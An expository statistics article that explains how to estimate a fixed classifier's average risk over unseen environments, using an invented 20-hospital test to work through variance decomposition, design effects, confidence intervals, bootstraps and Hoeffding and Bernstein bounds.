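# Estimating a fixed predictor's out-of-distribution risk from a sample of test environments

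## Environments, average risk and the fixed predictor

Out-of-distribution risk is the expected loss of a trained predictor on data from sources other than those that supplied its training data. It matters whenever a developer trains a system in a few places and releases it in many, such as a diagnostic classifier used in new hospitals or a wildlife-recognition model used at new camera sites. An evaluator can't test such a system everywhere in advance, but can test it in a random sample of places and use the mean result as an estimate for the whole population of places, just as a survey uses a random sample of respondents.

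In an invented example, a developer trains a classifier on 200 images from each of 12 hospitals. The classifier labels each image as disease present or disease absent. In learning theory it is called a predictor, a function from inputs to predicted labels, and is written w. A loss function, ℓ, compares the predicted label with the correct one and returns a number. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the mean loss over a set of images is the error rate. Risk is expected loss, the mean over an unlimited supply of images from some stated source. The classifier's error rate on its training images is 0.12. An evaluator then tests the finished classifier on 200 labelled images from each of 20 other hospitals, picked at random.

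Invented test results for one classifier at 20 hospitals, 200 images each, in order of error rate:

| Hospital | Wrong labels | Error rate | Hospital | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.08 | 11 | 38 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 12 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.11 | 13 | 42 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.12 | 14 | 44 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 26 | 0.13 | 15 | 46 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.14 | 16 | 50 | 0.25 |
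| 7 | 30 | 0.15 | 17 | 54 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.16 | 18 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 34 | 0.17 | 19 | 70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.18 | 20 | 88 | 0.44 |

The 20 error rates have a mean of 0.20 and a sample variance of 0.0080, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09.

### From one hospital to a population of hospitals

An environment is a source of data with its own probability distribution. For example, each hospital has its own patients, scanners and labelling habits, and therefore its own distribution over pairs of image and correct label. An environment is often called a "domain" or, in federated learning, a "client". Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, uses "environment" for the whole population of learning problems, which can mislead readers who move between the two literatures.

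Write D for an environment and (x, y) for an input with its correct label. The environment risk of w is its expected loss in D:

L_D(w) = E[ ℓ(w(x), y) ], where (x, y) ~ D.

For hospital 20 this is the error rate the classifier would reach over an endless run of that hospital's images, and 0.44 is a measurement of it from 200. The meta-distribution, ν, is the probability distribution from which environments come. In the example it can be as plain as a lottery in which every hospital on a long national register, apart from the 12 that supplied training data, has the same chance of selection. The average risk is the mean of the environment risk over that lottery:

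L(w) = E[ L_D(w) ], where D ~ ν.

This is the quantity to estimate. The notation follows *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, a 2025 theoretical analysis by Dong, Gong and colleagues.

Average risk, so defined, is an average over hospitals, not patients, so a small clinic counts as much as a large university hospital. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, make the choice explicit by giving each client a weight, which can be equal for all clients or proportional to the amount of data each has. Neither weighting is correct in general. If the predictor has a higher error rate at small hospitals than at large ones, the average error rate over hospitals will exceed the average over patients, so anyone who publishes an "average error" should state which it is.

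The data arise in two steps. The evaluator draws environments D_1, …, D_K independently from ν and then, inside each one, draws n labelled examples independently from its distribution. Let L̂_k(w) stand for the mean loss on the n examples from D_k. The test estimate is the mean of these K numbers, each environment counting equally:

L̂(w) = ( L̂_1(w) + … + L̂_K(w) ) / K.

In the example K = 20, n = 200 and L̂(w) = 0.20.

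Two images from the same hospital share a scanner and a patient population, so the 4,000 test images are not independent draws from one large pool. The research note *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data* treats such data as exchangeable, meaning that reordering the sequence does not change its joint probabilities. The long-run mean loss is then a random variable, rather than the constant it would be for independent draws from a single distribution. Here it is L_D(w), whose value depends on which hospital was drawn.

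### Origins and relatives of the setting

Blanchard, Lee and Scott formalized the problem in 2011 in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Their motivating example was flow cytometry, which measures individual cells from a blood sample. A pathologist has to separate the relevant cells from the rest by hand before making a diagnosis. The paper models each patient as a distribution over cells. It assumes that patients are drawn independently from a distribution over such distributions, and that cells are drawn independently within each patient. The error of a prediction rule is then its expected loss on a newly drawn patient. In the experiment, the proposed method was trained on 10 patients and tested on 25 others. It mislabelled 1.32% of cells in the training patients and 2.29% in the test patients.

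The idea of a distribution over learning problems predates the 2011 setting. Baxter had already described a learner that samples n tasks from a distribution and then m examples from each. That learner later trains on labelled examples from the new task, whereas the 2011 setting provides no labels from the new environment. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit Baxter with the first distribution over tasks, and Muandet and colleagues with coining the name "domain generalization" in 2013. They regard their own 2011 paper as the first on the problem. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, also credit that paper with the first analysis of how well a finite set of domains estimates the average risk.

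The 2021 paper also relaxes the two-step model. Its "agnostic" version requires only that the samples, each treated as a single unit, are independent draws from one distribution over samples. It assumes nothing about the structure within a sample. For example, hospitals often contribute several images of the same patient, which violates independence within a hospital but not the weaker assumption.

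Other branches of learning theory use the same construction. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, which studies decision trees and feature selection among other problems, uses a meta-distribution over domains. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train one model together without sharing their data, and most eventual users may never take part in the training. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Long and Mao, 2025) therefore defines a "global true risk" by the same double expectation as L(w). *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) studies the problem closest to the hospital one. A server sends a given model to K clients, collects one loss value from each, and bounds the model's average loss over unseen clients from the same meta-distribution.

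Research on federated learning also has terms for the two parts of the difference between the training error of 0.12 and the test estimate of 0.20. Yuan and colleagues define the out-of-sample gap as the rise in loss from the training data to new data from the same clients, and the participation gap as the further rise from those clients to clients that took no part in training. They found participation gaps in all six of their image and text tasks. To measure both gaps, a developer has to withhold some clients entirely and some data from each of the remaining ones. The developer in the invented example withheld no images from the 12 source hospitals, so the difference of 0.08 estimates the two gaps combined and can't be divided between them.

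### What "out-of-distribution" covers

Every test hospital differs in distribution from the 12 source hospitals, so the test is out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense. But the new hospitals are further draws from a known kind of population. Yuan and colleagues point out that as more clients join the training, the training data come to resemble the deployment data, whereas in the usual out-of-distribution set-up the two never converge. A new type of scanner that no hospital on the register owns is outside ν, so the 20 test results give no evidence about it. Najafi and colleagues give the example of a developer who can test an app only on users in Hong Kong but hopes to release it in New York. To say anything about New York, they have to assume a known limit on how far its meta-distribution is from Hong Kong's.

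Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls the general problem "unsolvable without assumptions". For example, an untested hospital could have the same images as hospital 1 but with the two labels swapped in its records. If the classifier's true error rate at hospital 1 is 0.08, its error rate at this other hospital is 0.92, and nothing in the table rules out such a hospital. Because a lottery chose which hospitals to test, the tested and untested groups differ only by chance, and probability theory limits how large chance differences are likely to be.

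Arjovsky still has three objections to meta-distributions. Prior knowledge about likely environments can seldom be written down as a probability distribution, and the integrals over it would often be intractable. These two objections matter to a developer who wants to train a predictor by minimising such an integral, but much less to an evaluator, who needs to be able to draw from ν but doesn't need a formula for it. His third objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the assumption that environments are independent draws from one meta-distribution is often too strong. Whether it holds for a given set of hospitals depends on how the evaluator recruited them.

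### What "fixed" requires

A predictor is fixed if the developer chose it without using the test environments. This rules out training on the 20 test hospitals, tuning the classifier's decision threshold on them, and testing several versions there and keeping the best. However the predictor was otherwise developed, the test estimate is an estimate of its average risk, even if training was careless or the 12 source hospitals were a poor sample of the register.

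This condition is used to show that the test estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals L(w). For a fixed test hospital D_k, the expected value of L̂_k(w) over the draw of images is the environment risk L_{D_k}(w), because w does not depend on those images. The hospital D_k is itself drawn from ν, so the expected value of L_{D_k}(w) is L(w). The test estimate is the mean of K quantities that each have expectation L(w), so its expectation is also L(w). Dong and colleagues make the same argument, treating the predictor as a constant because training is independent of the target domains. The argument works for any n, even a single image per hospital. It does not require the test hospitals to be independent of one another, although the usual bounds on the size of the error do.

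The first step fails without the condition. A lookup table that had memorised the 4,000 test images would have a measured loss of zero whatever its average risk. A milder form of the same effect is why 0.12 should not be read as an estimate of L(w), since the learning algorithm selected this w partly because its loss on those 2,400 images was low.

Unbiasedness means that if many evaluators each drew a fresh set of 20 hospitals, their estimates would average out to L(w). Any single estimate could still miss by an amount that depends on how much the predictor's risk varies across hospitals and how many hospitals the evaluator tested.

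A fixed predictor can treat hospitals differently. The rule that Blanchard and colleagues studied in 2011 takes the new environment's unlabelled data as an additional input, so it can behave differently in each environment while the rule itself stays the same. Such a rule counts as fixed, but they point out that its risk depends on how many unlabelled examples it receives. A fair test would supply about as many as the rule will have in use.

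### Average, next environment, worst case

People who ask how well a classifier will perform "in new hospitals" may mean any of three quantities. One is the average risk, L(w), which is a single unknown number. It is the right quantity for a developer who will install the classifier at many sites and is responsible for its overall performance.

The director of a hospital about to adopt the classifier cares about L_D(w) for that hospital. Before anyone knows which hospital it is, L_D(w) is random with mean L(w), so it would remain uncertain even if L(w) were known exactly. In the table, 8 of the 20 hospitals have error rates above the mean of 0.20, and one has more than twice the mean. Baxter noted, for a related quantity, that a low average does not rule out very bad performance on some tasks, and used Markov's inequality to limit how common such tasks can be. Applied here, the inequality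 caps the share of hospitals with an error rate of γ or more at L(w)/γ. If L(w) were exactly 0.20, at most 40% of hospitals could have an error rate of 0.5 or higher, which gives the director little reassurance. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, seek a sharper statement of the same kind, namely the smallest t such that the environment risk is at most t with probability at least α.

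The worst case is the largest value of L_D(w) over all environments that could occur. Arjovsky uses it as the main measure of out-of-distribution performance, and it is the natural choice when disastrous performance at even one site would be intolerable. Eastwood and colleagues object that predictors built for the worst case tend to be too conservative, because the worst outcomes are unlikely in practice, but they concede that a predictor that performs well on average can still perform poorly on large groups of environments.

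The worst case poses a more basic difficulty for an evaluator, because a sample of environments cannot bound it without further assumptions. Suppose that the classifier mislabels every image at 1% of the hospitals on the register. The chance that 20 random draws miss all of them is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 82%. If the share is one in a thousand, the chance is 98%. However many hospitals the evaluator tests, a small enough share will almost certainly be missed, yet the worst-case error rate is still 1. The average, L(w), is far less sensitive, since 1% of hospitals can add at most 0.01 to it, so it can be estimated from a sample even though the maximum cannot.

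A bound on the worst case therefore requires knowledge of how environments can differ. An example of Arjovsky's shows how badly a predictor can fail without that knowledge. The target Y is the sum of an input X₁ and random noise, each with variance 1, so that Y has variance 2. A second input, X₂, equals βY plus noise of variance 1, and β varies between environments. Suppose an evaluator sees only environments with β = 10 and β = 20. In both, a predictor that outputs X₂/15 has a mean squared error of about 0.23, compared with 1 for a predictor that outputs X₁. At β = −200, the error of X₂/15 is about 411, while the error of X₁ is still 1. Arjovsky points out that the relation between X₂ and Y changes between the two observed environments, which is a reason to discard X₂. But the largest error X₂/15 can have depends on the range of β, which the evaluator cannot determine from two environments.

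## The estimate and where its error comes from

The test estimate can differ from the average risk because the evaluator tested only 20 hospitals from a long register and labelled only 200 images at each. The variance of the estimate has one term for the sampling of hospitals and one for the sampling of images. In the running example, about nine-tenths of the variance comes from the choice of hospitals, so labelling more images at the same 20 hospitals would improve the estimate very little.

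For a fixed predictor w, E[ L̂_k(w) ] = E[ L_{D_k}(w) ] = L(w) at every test hospital, so the estimate is unbiased and its expected squared error equals its variance.

### Variance between and within hospitals

The law of total variance applies to any quantity that arises in two random steps. It adds the variance of the expected result after the first step to the average variance that the second step contributes. For the measured error rate at one hospital, the first step draws the hospital and the second draws its images:

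Var( L̂_k(w) ) = Var( L_{D_k}(w) ) + E[ Var( L̂_k(w) | D_k ) ] = τ² + σ_w²/n.

Here τ² is the between-environment variance, the variance of the environment risk across the meta-distribution. The within-environment variance, σ_w², is the variance of the loss on a single example inside an environment, averaged over environments. It appears divided by n because L̂_k(w) is a mean of n independent losses. If the K environments are also independent of one another, which hospitals with a shared owner or scanner supplier may not be, the variance of their mean is smaller by a factor of K:

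Var( L̂(w) ) = τ²/K + σ_w²/(Kn).

Adding hospitals reduces both terms, while adding images per hospital reduces only the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a language model's benchmark score in the same way, with questions in place of hospitals and repeated answers to each question in place of images. In a worked example where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and using six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

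An evaluator can find the standard error, the estimated standard deviation of the test estimate, without knowing the two terms separately. Each measured error rate has variance τ² + σ_w²/n, so the sample variance of the 20 rates, S² = 0.0080, estimates that sum. The standard error is √(S²/K) = √(0.0080/20) = 0.020.

The separate terms do matter for planning a larger test. With a loss of 0 or 1, the variance of the loss inside a hospital with error rate p is p(1 − p). Averaging p(1 − p) over the 20 measured rates and multiplying by n/(n − 1), to correct for estimating each p from the same images, gives 0.153. Label noise therefore adds 0.153/200, or about 0.0008, to the variance of each measured rate. Subtracting this from 0.0080 leaves an estimate of 0.0072 for τ², so the hospitals' true error rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.085.

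Even with unlimited labels at every hospital, the standard error would be √(0.0072/20) = 0.019, barely below the present 0.020.

Twenty hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ². If the measured rates followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for τ² would run from about 0.004 to 0.016. The subtraction can produce a negative number when hospitals differ little or supply few images, and analysts then usually set the estimate to zero.

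### Why 4,000 images are worth about 400

Treating the 4,000 images as independent draws from one pool would give a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80/4000) = 0.006, less than a third of the correct figure. Survey statisticians call the ratio of the true variance to the variance under independent sampling the design effect. Here it is 0.00040/0.00004, or about 10, so the 4,000 images give about as precise an estimate of L(w) as 400 images would if each came from a separately drawn hospital.

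The same factor follows from the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance of a single loss that lies between environments:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ_w²).

Under independent sampling the variance of the estimate would be (τ² + σ_w²)/(Kn). Dividing the actual variance by this gives

design effect = (nτ² + σ_w²) / (τ² + σ_w²) = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

In the example, ρ = 0.0072/(0.0072 + 0.153) = 0.045, and 1 + 199 × 0.045 is again about 10. Even this small correlation matters because the formula multiplies it by 199. Economists call this expression the Moulton factor, and MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the mistakes from ignoring it "can be enormous when clusters are large". A cluster here is any group of observations that may be correlated, such as the images from one hospital.

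Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when it did not. The ratio, 3.05, is close to the 3.16 in the hospital example. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

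The loss of information comes from how the evaluator collected the images. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a text classifier whose accuracy varied by writer. The ordinary formula for independent data worked well when Anglin drew 1,200 texts directly from the whole population, about 2.6 per writer. It failed when Anglin drew writers first and then took many texts from each, which is the same design as the hospital test.

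The smaller standard error would be appropriate if the developer planned to use the classifier only at these 20 hospitals. The random draw of hospitals would then no longer matter, and label noise would be the only source of error. The standard error would be √(0.153/4000), which is also 0.006. Anglin asks analysts to decide whether a classifier will ever process texts from people outside the sample. The corresponding question here is whether the classifier will ever process images from a hospital outside these 20.

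### More labels or more hospitals

*Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data* raises the question of whether a learner gains more from extra data per source or from extra sources. An evaluator of a fixed predictor can answer the corresponding question with the variance formula, given the cost of collecting each.

Suppose that recruiting a hospital costs c times as much as labelling an image. With a budget of B, measured in labels, the evaluator can afford K = B/(c + n) hospitals. Substituting this into the variance gives

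Var( L̂(w) ) = (c + n)(τ² + σ_w²/n)/B = ( cτ² + σ_w² + nτ² + cσ_w²/n )/B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and the derivative of their sum is zero when τ² = cσ_w²/n². The best number of labels per environment is therefore

n* = √( c σ_w²/τ² ).

This formula does not depend on the budget, so an evaluator with a larger budget should recruit more hospitals and label the same number of images at each. *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials (2026)* derives the same kind of square-root rule for medical trials with separate prices per cluster and per participant.

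With c = 100, n* = √(100 × 0.153/0.0072), or about 46. At that price the test in the example cost 20 × (100 + 200) = 6,000 units. The following designs cost the same or slightly less:

| Images per hospital | Hospitals | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.027 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.017 |
| 46 | 41 | 1,886 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 48 | 1,200 | 0.017 |
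| 10 | 54 | 540 | 0.020 |

The evaluator could have matched the precision of the actual test with 540 images from 54 hospitals. The table also shows that any n between 25 and 100 comes close to the minimum. This matters because τ² is uncertain. Its rough interval of 0.004 to 0.016 would put n* anywhere from about 30 to 60, and every value in that range is a reasonable choice.

Anglin gives a comparable calculation for 400 labelled texts, an accuracy of 0.90 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval has a half-width of 0.043 with 10 texts per person. With 50 texts per person, the half-width is 0.093 because the 400 labels come from only 8 people.

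Some levels of precision can't be reached without more environments. To estimate the classifier's average risk to within 0.02 at 95% confidence, the evaluator would need about 80 hospitals with 200 labeled images each. With 20 hospitals, the margin of error would be about 0.04 even with unlimited labels.

### Unequal numbers of images

The test estimate is the mean of the K error rates. The pooled mean divides the number of wrong labels by the total number of images, so it weights each hospital by the number of images it supplied. The two averages are equal when every hospital supplies the same number of images, so with 200 from each, both are 0.20.

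Suppose instead that hospital 20 had supplied 1,000 images, with the same error rate of 0.44, and the other 19 had supplied 200 each. The pooled mean would be 1,152 wrong labels out of 4,800 images, or 0.24, while the mean of the 20 error rates would still be 0.20. Neither figure is a miscalculation. As the number of hospitals grows, the pooled mean approaches a size-weighted risk,

E[ n_D L_D(w) ] / E[ n_D ] = L(w) + Cov( n_D, L_D(w) ) / E[ n_D ],

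where n_D is the number of images that environment D supplies. The two targets differ whenever sample size and risk are correlated. If the hospitals supply images in proportion to their patient numbers, the size-weighted risk is the average over patients, which a health ministry may well want. Often, though, the sizes reflect how much labelling each hospital was willing to do, and a mean weighted by willingness to label describes no population of interest.

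Even when size and risk are unrelated, so that both methods estimate L(w), pooling can increase the variance of the estimate. If λ_k is the weight of hospital k, the between-environment part of the variance is τ² times the sum of the λ_k². Equal weights make that sum 1/20. In the altered example, hospital 20 has a weight of 0.21 in the pooled mean and the sum is about 1/13, the same as for 13 equally weighted hospitals. The weights that minimise the variance are proportional to 1/(τ² + σ_w²/n_k). They would give hospital 20 only 8% more weight than each of the others, although its sample is five times as large, so equal weights give almost the minimum variance.

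Equal weighting makes the estimate noisier when some samples are tiny. The label-noise term becomes σ_w²/K² times the sum of 1/n_k, so a clinic with 5 images contributes as much noise as 40 hospitals with 200 images each. In a test of 20 hospitals, one such clinic would raise the standard error from 0.020 to about 0.022, a modest increase that is worth accepting to keep the right target. The formula √(S²/K) still works, because S²/K is an unbiased estimate of the variance even when the n_k differ. Najafi and colleagues also weight clients equally in their bound on average loss, whatever the size of each client's dataset.

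### Confidence intervals from few environments

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The proportion it actually captures is its coverage. The simplest interval for L(w) treats the 20 error rates as 20 observations and ignores the images behind them:

L̂(w) ± t · S/√K.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom. It is 2.09, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution, because S is an estimate. The interval is 0.20 ± 0.042, or 0.16 to 0.24. An evaluator who treated the images as independent would report 0.19 to 0.21. If the true standard error is 0.020, an interval that narrow would contain L(w) in only about 46% of tests.

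The t-interval has exactly 95% coverage if the measured error rates follow a normal distribution. The rates in the example have a long upper tail, so a sample that happens to miss the worst hospitals gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too short. Without hospital 20, the mean would fall to 0.187 and the standard error to 0.016. MacKinnon and colleagues advise analysts to recompute their estimate with each cluster left out in turn and to publish the results, which here would show how much the estimate depends on any one hospital.

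Cluster-robust standard errors extend the calculation to regressions and pooled means. They allow any pattern of correlation within a cluster and assume none between clusters. In the hospital example, Miller's cluster-robust formula gives 0.0195. The usual correction for a small number of clusters multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1), which raises the standard error to 0.0200, the same as in the simple calculation. The jackknife, which computes the variance from the leave-one-out estimates, also gives 0.0200.

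The methods give different results when cluster sizes are very unequal and the estimate pools all observations. MacKinnon and colleagues argue that no number of clusters is a safe minimum. They say the usual cluster-robust standard error with a t distribution can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. In one extreme simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half of all observations, tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it nearly 50% of the time. Real data on US companies can be this unequal when clustered by state of incorporation, because about half of the companies are incorporated in Delaware. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference (2023)* includes simulations with 50 clusters in those proportions and describes jackknife methods as "remarkably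 robust" to unequal sizes. However, MacKinnon and colleagues note that even the jackknife rejects too often in such a case.

Anglin's simulations are closer to the hospital test because they concern the accuracy of one finished classifier. Each simulated person had their own probability of a correct classification, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts each, and repeated the draw 1,000 times for each number of people. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the grouping of texts by person covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time, as expected with a design effect of about 4.

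With 20 people, an interval that used the effective sample size (the number of texts divided by the design effect) had 93.0% coverage. A further adjustment for the 19 degrees of freedom raised it to 94.7%. Applying both adjustments to the hospitals reduces the 4,000 images to an effective 351. Wilson's interval for a proportion, one of the two that Anglin recommends adjusting this way, then runs from 0.162 to 0.245. It is slightly higher than the t-interval because Wilson's method shifts the centre towards 0.5.

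Bootstrap methods replace the formula with resampling. The cluster bootstrap draws 20 hospitals from the observed 20 with replacement, keeps all the images of each, and recomputes the mean. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. With few clusters this interval is too narrow, because the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K and the method does not account for the uncertainty in S. The interval would be about 9% shorter than the t-interval for 20 hospitals and more than a third shorter for 5. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage and stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

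The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the images inside each chosen hospital. This counts label noise twice, because the measured error rates already contain it, and raises the bootstrap standard error in the hospital example from 0.0195 to 0.0204. Anglin tested a version that added one artificial person with one correct and one incorrect classification. With 20 people, its coverage was 94.7%, compared with 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap with the same addition. With only about three texts per person, label noise is much larger, and counting it twice made the intervals wider than necessary.

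To get an interval for L(w), evaluators have to resample the hospitals, whichever bootstrap they use. Published procedures often hold the corresponding level fixed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice (2026)*, on testing AI agents that operate ordinary software, weights each app equally and resamples only within apps, because the apps are a curated set and not a random sample. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments (2026)* describes a bootstrap that resamples training runs and the items inside each out-of-distribution test set, but keeps the same test sets. Both choices suit conclusions about the chosen apps or test sets. Applied to the 20 hospitals, they would give the standard error of 0.006, which leaves out the variation due to which hospitals were sampled.

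Economists often prefer the wild cluster bootstrap when clusters are few. To test whether L(w) could be 0.25, for example, the method subtracts 0.25 from each hospital's error rate, flips the signs of the differences at random, and checks whether the observed t-statistic is unusual among those from the flipped data. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it as a routine check. *Randomization Inference (2024)* cautions that with few clusters the method's validity appears to require covariates with similar distributions in every cluster. A simple mean has no covariates that could differ. But flipping signs treats deviations above and below the mean as equally likely, which is doubtful here because the hospitals' error rates have a long upper tail.

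Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, go further and advise against intervals based on the central limit theorem for small language-model benchmarks. Most of the formulas above rely on the theorem's normal approximation. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. When questions came in groups, the ordinary interval, the cluster-robust interval and the bootstrap all had the wrong coverage, but intervals from a Bayesian model had the right coverage. In that model, each group's accuracy is a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The model starts from a prior distribution for the overall accuracy and the spread between groups, and updates both from the number of correct answers in each group.

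In their main experiment, Bowyer and colleagues simulated data from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which favoured that analysis. They also tried mismatched priors, and the Bayesian analysis generally still had coverage at least as good as the normal approximation's. The hospital test has far more data than their benchmarks when counted in images, but it has only 20 independent units, so their warning still applies.

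Miller, by contrast, considers the central limit theorem sufficient for benchmarks with many questions. The two positions are compatible, since Miller's clustered examples have at least 250 groups. Judging by the simulations, a t-interval or a similar adjustment is better than the normal approximation at K = 20, but the adjusted interval's coverage still depends on the unknown shape of the distribution of hospital error rates. An interval with guaranteed coverage at any K has to be built from something else, such as the fact that an error rate can't exceed 1.

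## Bounds that assume only a bounded loss

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, and this alone gives the test estimate a guaranteed margin of error for any number of environments. The guaranteed margin is wider, however. The tightest bounds that hold for every distribution of hospital error rates put the classifier's average risk below about 0.32, while a one-sided 95% t-interval puts it below 0.235.

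Underestimating the risk is usually worse than overestimating it, so an evaluator will mostly want a one-sided upper bound, a number that is at least L(w) with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The radius is the distance between the upper bound and the test estimate.

### From 4,000 images to 20 bounded numbers

X_k denotes L̂_k(w), the measured error rate at hospital k. If the evaluator draws the hospitals independently, X_1, …, X_20 are independent draws of a variable that lies between 0 and 1 and has mean L(w). Every standard inequality for the mean of such a variable therefore applies, with sample size K = 20.

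The bounds need no separate term for n, the number of images per hospital. Label noise is already part of each X_k, so n matters only through the variance of X_k. If the evaluator labelled one image at each hospital and the classifier got 4 of the 20 wrong, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound would be 0.40. With 200 images per hospital and the same mean, the best available bound is 0.32.

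The reduction also works when images from one hospital depend on each other in any way, as long as their mean loss has the hospital's environment risk as its expected value. Hospitals may supply different numbers of images. If the loss runs from 0 to some known B, every radius is multiplied by B. For a loss with no upper limit, such as cross-entropy, there is no guarantee unless the evaluator truncates it.

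Published bounds for two-step sampling often do contain a separate term for n. Najafi and colleagues bound the average loss by applying Hoeffding's inequality K + 1 times, once to the true risks of the K clients and once to the examples of each client. All K + 1 statements have to hold together, so each gets a failure probability of only δ/(K + 1). With the constants in their proof and n examples per client, the radius is

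√( ln((K + 1)/δ) / (2K) ) + √( ln((K + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

For the 20 hospitals this is 0.39 + 0.12 = 0.51, while applying the same inequality once to the measured rates gives 0.27. The second term also grows slowly with K. With a million hospitals and 200 images at each, it would be about 0.2, even though label noise would have averaged out almost completely. The term is useful in the companion bound on the distribution of environment risks, because noise can push a measured rate across a threshold.

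The bound in *Beyond Finite Data* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2024) also has separate terms for domains and for images per domain. It holds for every predictor in a class at once, including one that the developer chose using the same data. An evaluator of a fixed predictor does not need that guarantee, and it makes the bound much looser. With 20 domains and 95% confidence, the domain term alone is 1.4, so the bound is vacuous.

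### Chebyshev and Hoeffding

Both inequalities start from Markov's, which caps the probability that a nonnegative variable reaches a given level at its mean divided by that level. Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's applied to the squared error:

P( |L̂(w) − L(w)| ≥ r ) ≤ Var( L̂(w) ) / r².

A variable between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, reached when it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the variance of the test estimate is at most 1/(4K). By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the estimate is off by at least r is then at most 1/(4Kr²). Setting this bound to δ gives r = 1/(2√(Kδ)), or 0.50 for the hospitals. The one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, lowers this only to 0.49.

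Hoeffding's inequality is Markov's applied to an exponential. For any λ > 0, a variable between 0 and 1 with mean L(w) satisfies

E[ exp( λ(L(w) − X_k) ) ] ≤ exp(λ²/8).

Because the X_k are independent, the expected value of the product over K hospitals is at most exp(Kλ²/8). The test estimate falls short of L(w) by r or more exactly when the product reaches exp(λKr), and by Markov's inequality this has a probability of at most exp(Kλ²/8 − λKr). The best choice, λ = 4r, gives

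P( L(w) − L̂(w) ≥ r ) ≤ exp(−2Kr²), and so r = √( ln(1/δ) / (2K) ).

With K = 20 and δ = 0.05 the radius is √(2.996/40) = 0.27, so the average risk is at most 0.47 with 95% confidence. The advantage over Chebyshev grows with the confidence level, because 1/δ now appears inside a logarithm. At 99.9% confidence Hoeffding's radius is 0.42, while Cantelli's exceeds 1.

Both results are weak because they allow for the largest possible variance, which is 1/4. The measured rates have a variance of 0.008, about a thirtieth of that. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper inequality that uses how close the mean is to 0 or 1. Here it lowers the upper bound only from 0.47 to 0.46, because a mean of 0.20 is still compatible with a large variance.

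### Using the variance

Bernstein's inequality follows the same steps with a different limit on the exponential. If v is the variance of X_k, the factor exp(λ²/8) becomes exp( v(e^λ − 1 − λ) ), which is close to exp(vλ²/2) for small λ. After optimising λ, the radius is

r = √( 2v ln(1/δ) / K ) + ln(1/δ) / (3K).

If v were exactly 0.008, this would be 0.049 + 0.050 = 0.10. The first term resembles the margin of error under a normal distribution. The second allows for rare, large values that barely affect the variance. With only 20 hospitals, it makes up half the radius.

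Chebyshev's method also improves when the variance is available. Its one-sided form gives a radius of 0.087, slightly better than Bernstein's 0.10. Bernstein's method is better at stricter confidence levels. At 99.9%, its radius is 0.19, compared with 0.63 for Chebyshev's.

Neither figure is a guarantee for the hospitals, because 0.008 is an estimate from the same 20 results. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the true variance with the sample variance S² and paid for the substitution explicitly. They first proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation is at most

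S + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (K − 1) ).

They then inserted this limit into the Bernstein-type bound, giving each of the two statements half of the permitted failure probability. The result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

r = √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / K ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(K − 1)).

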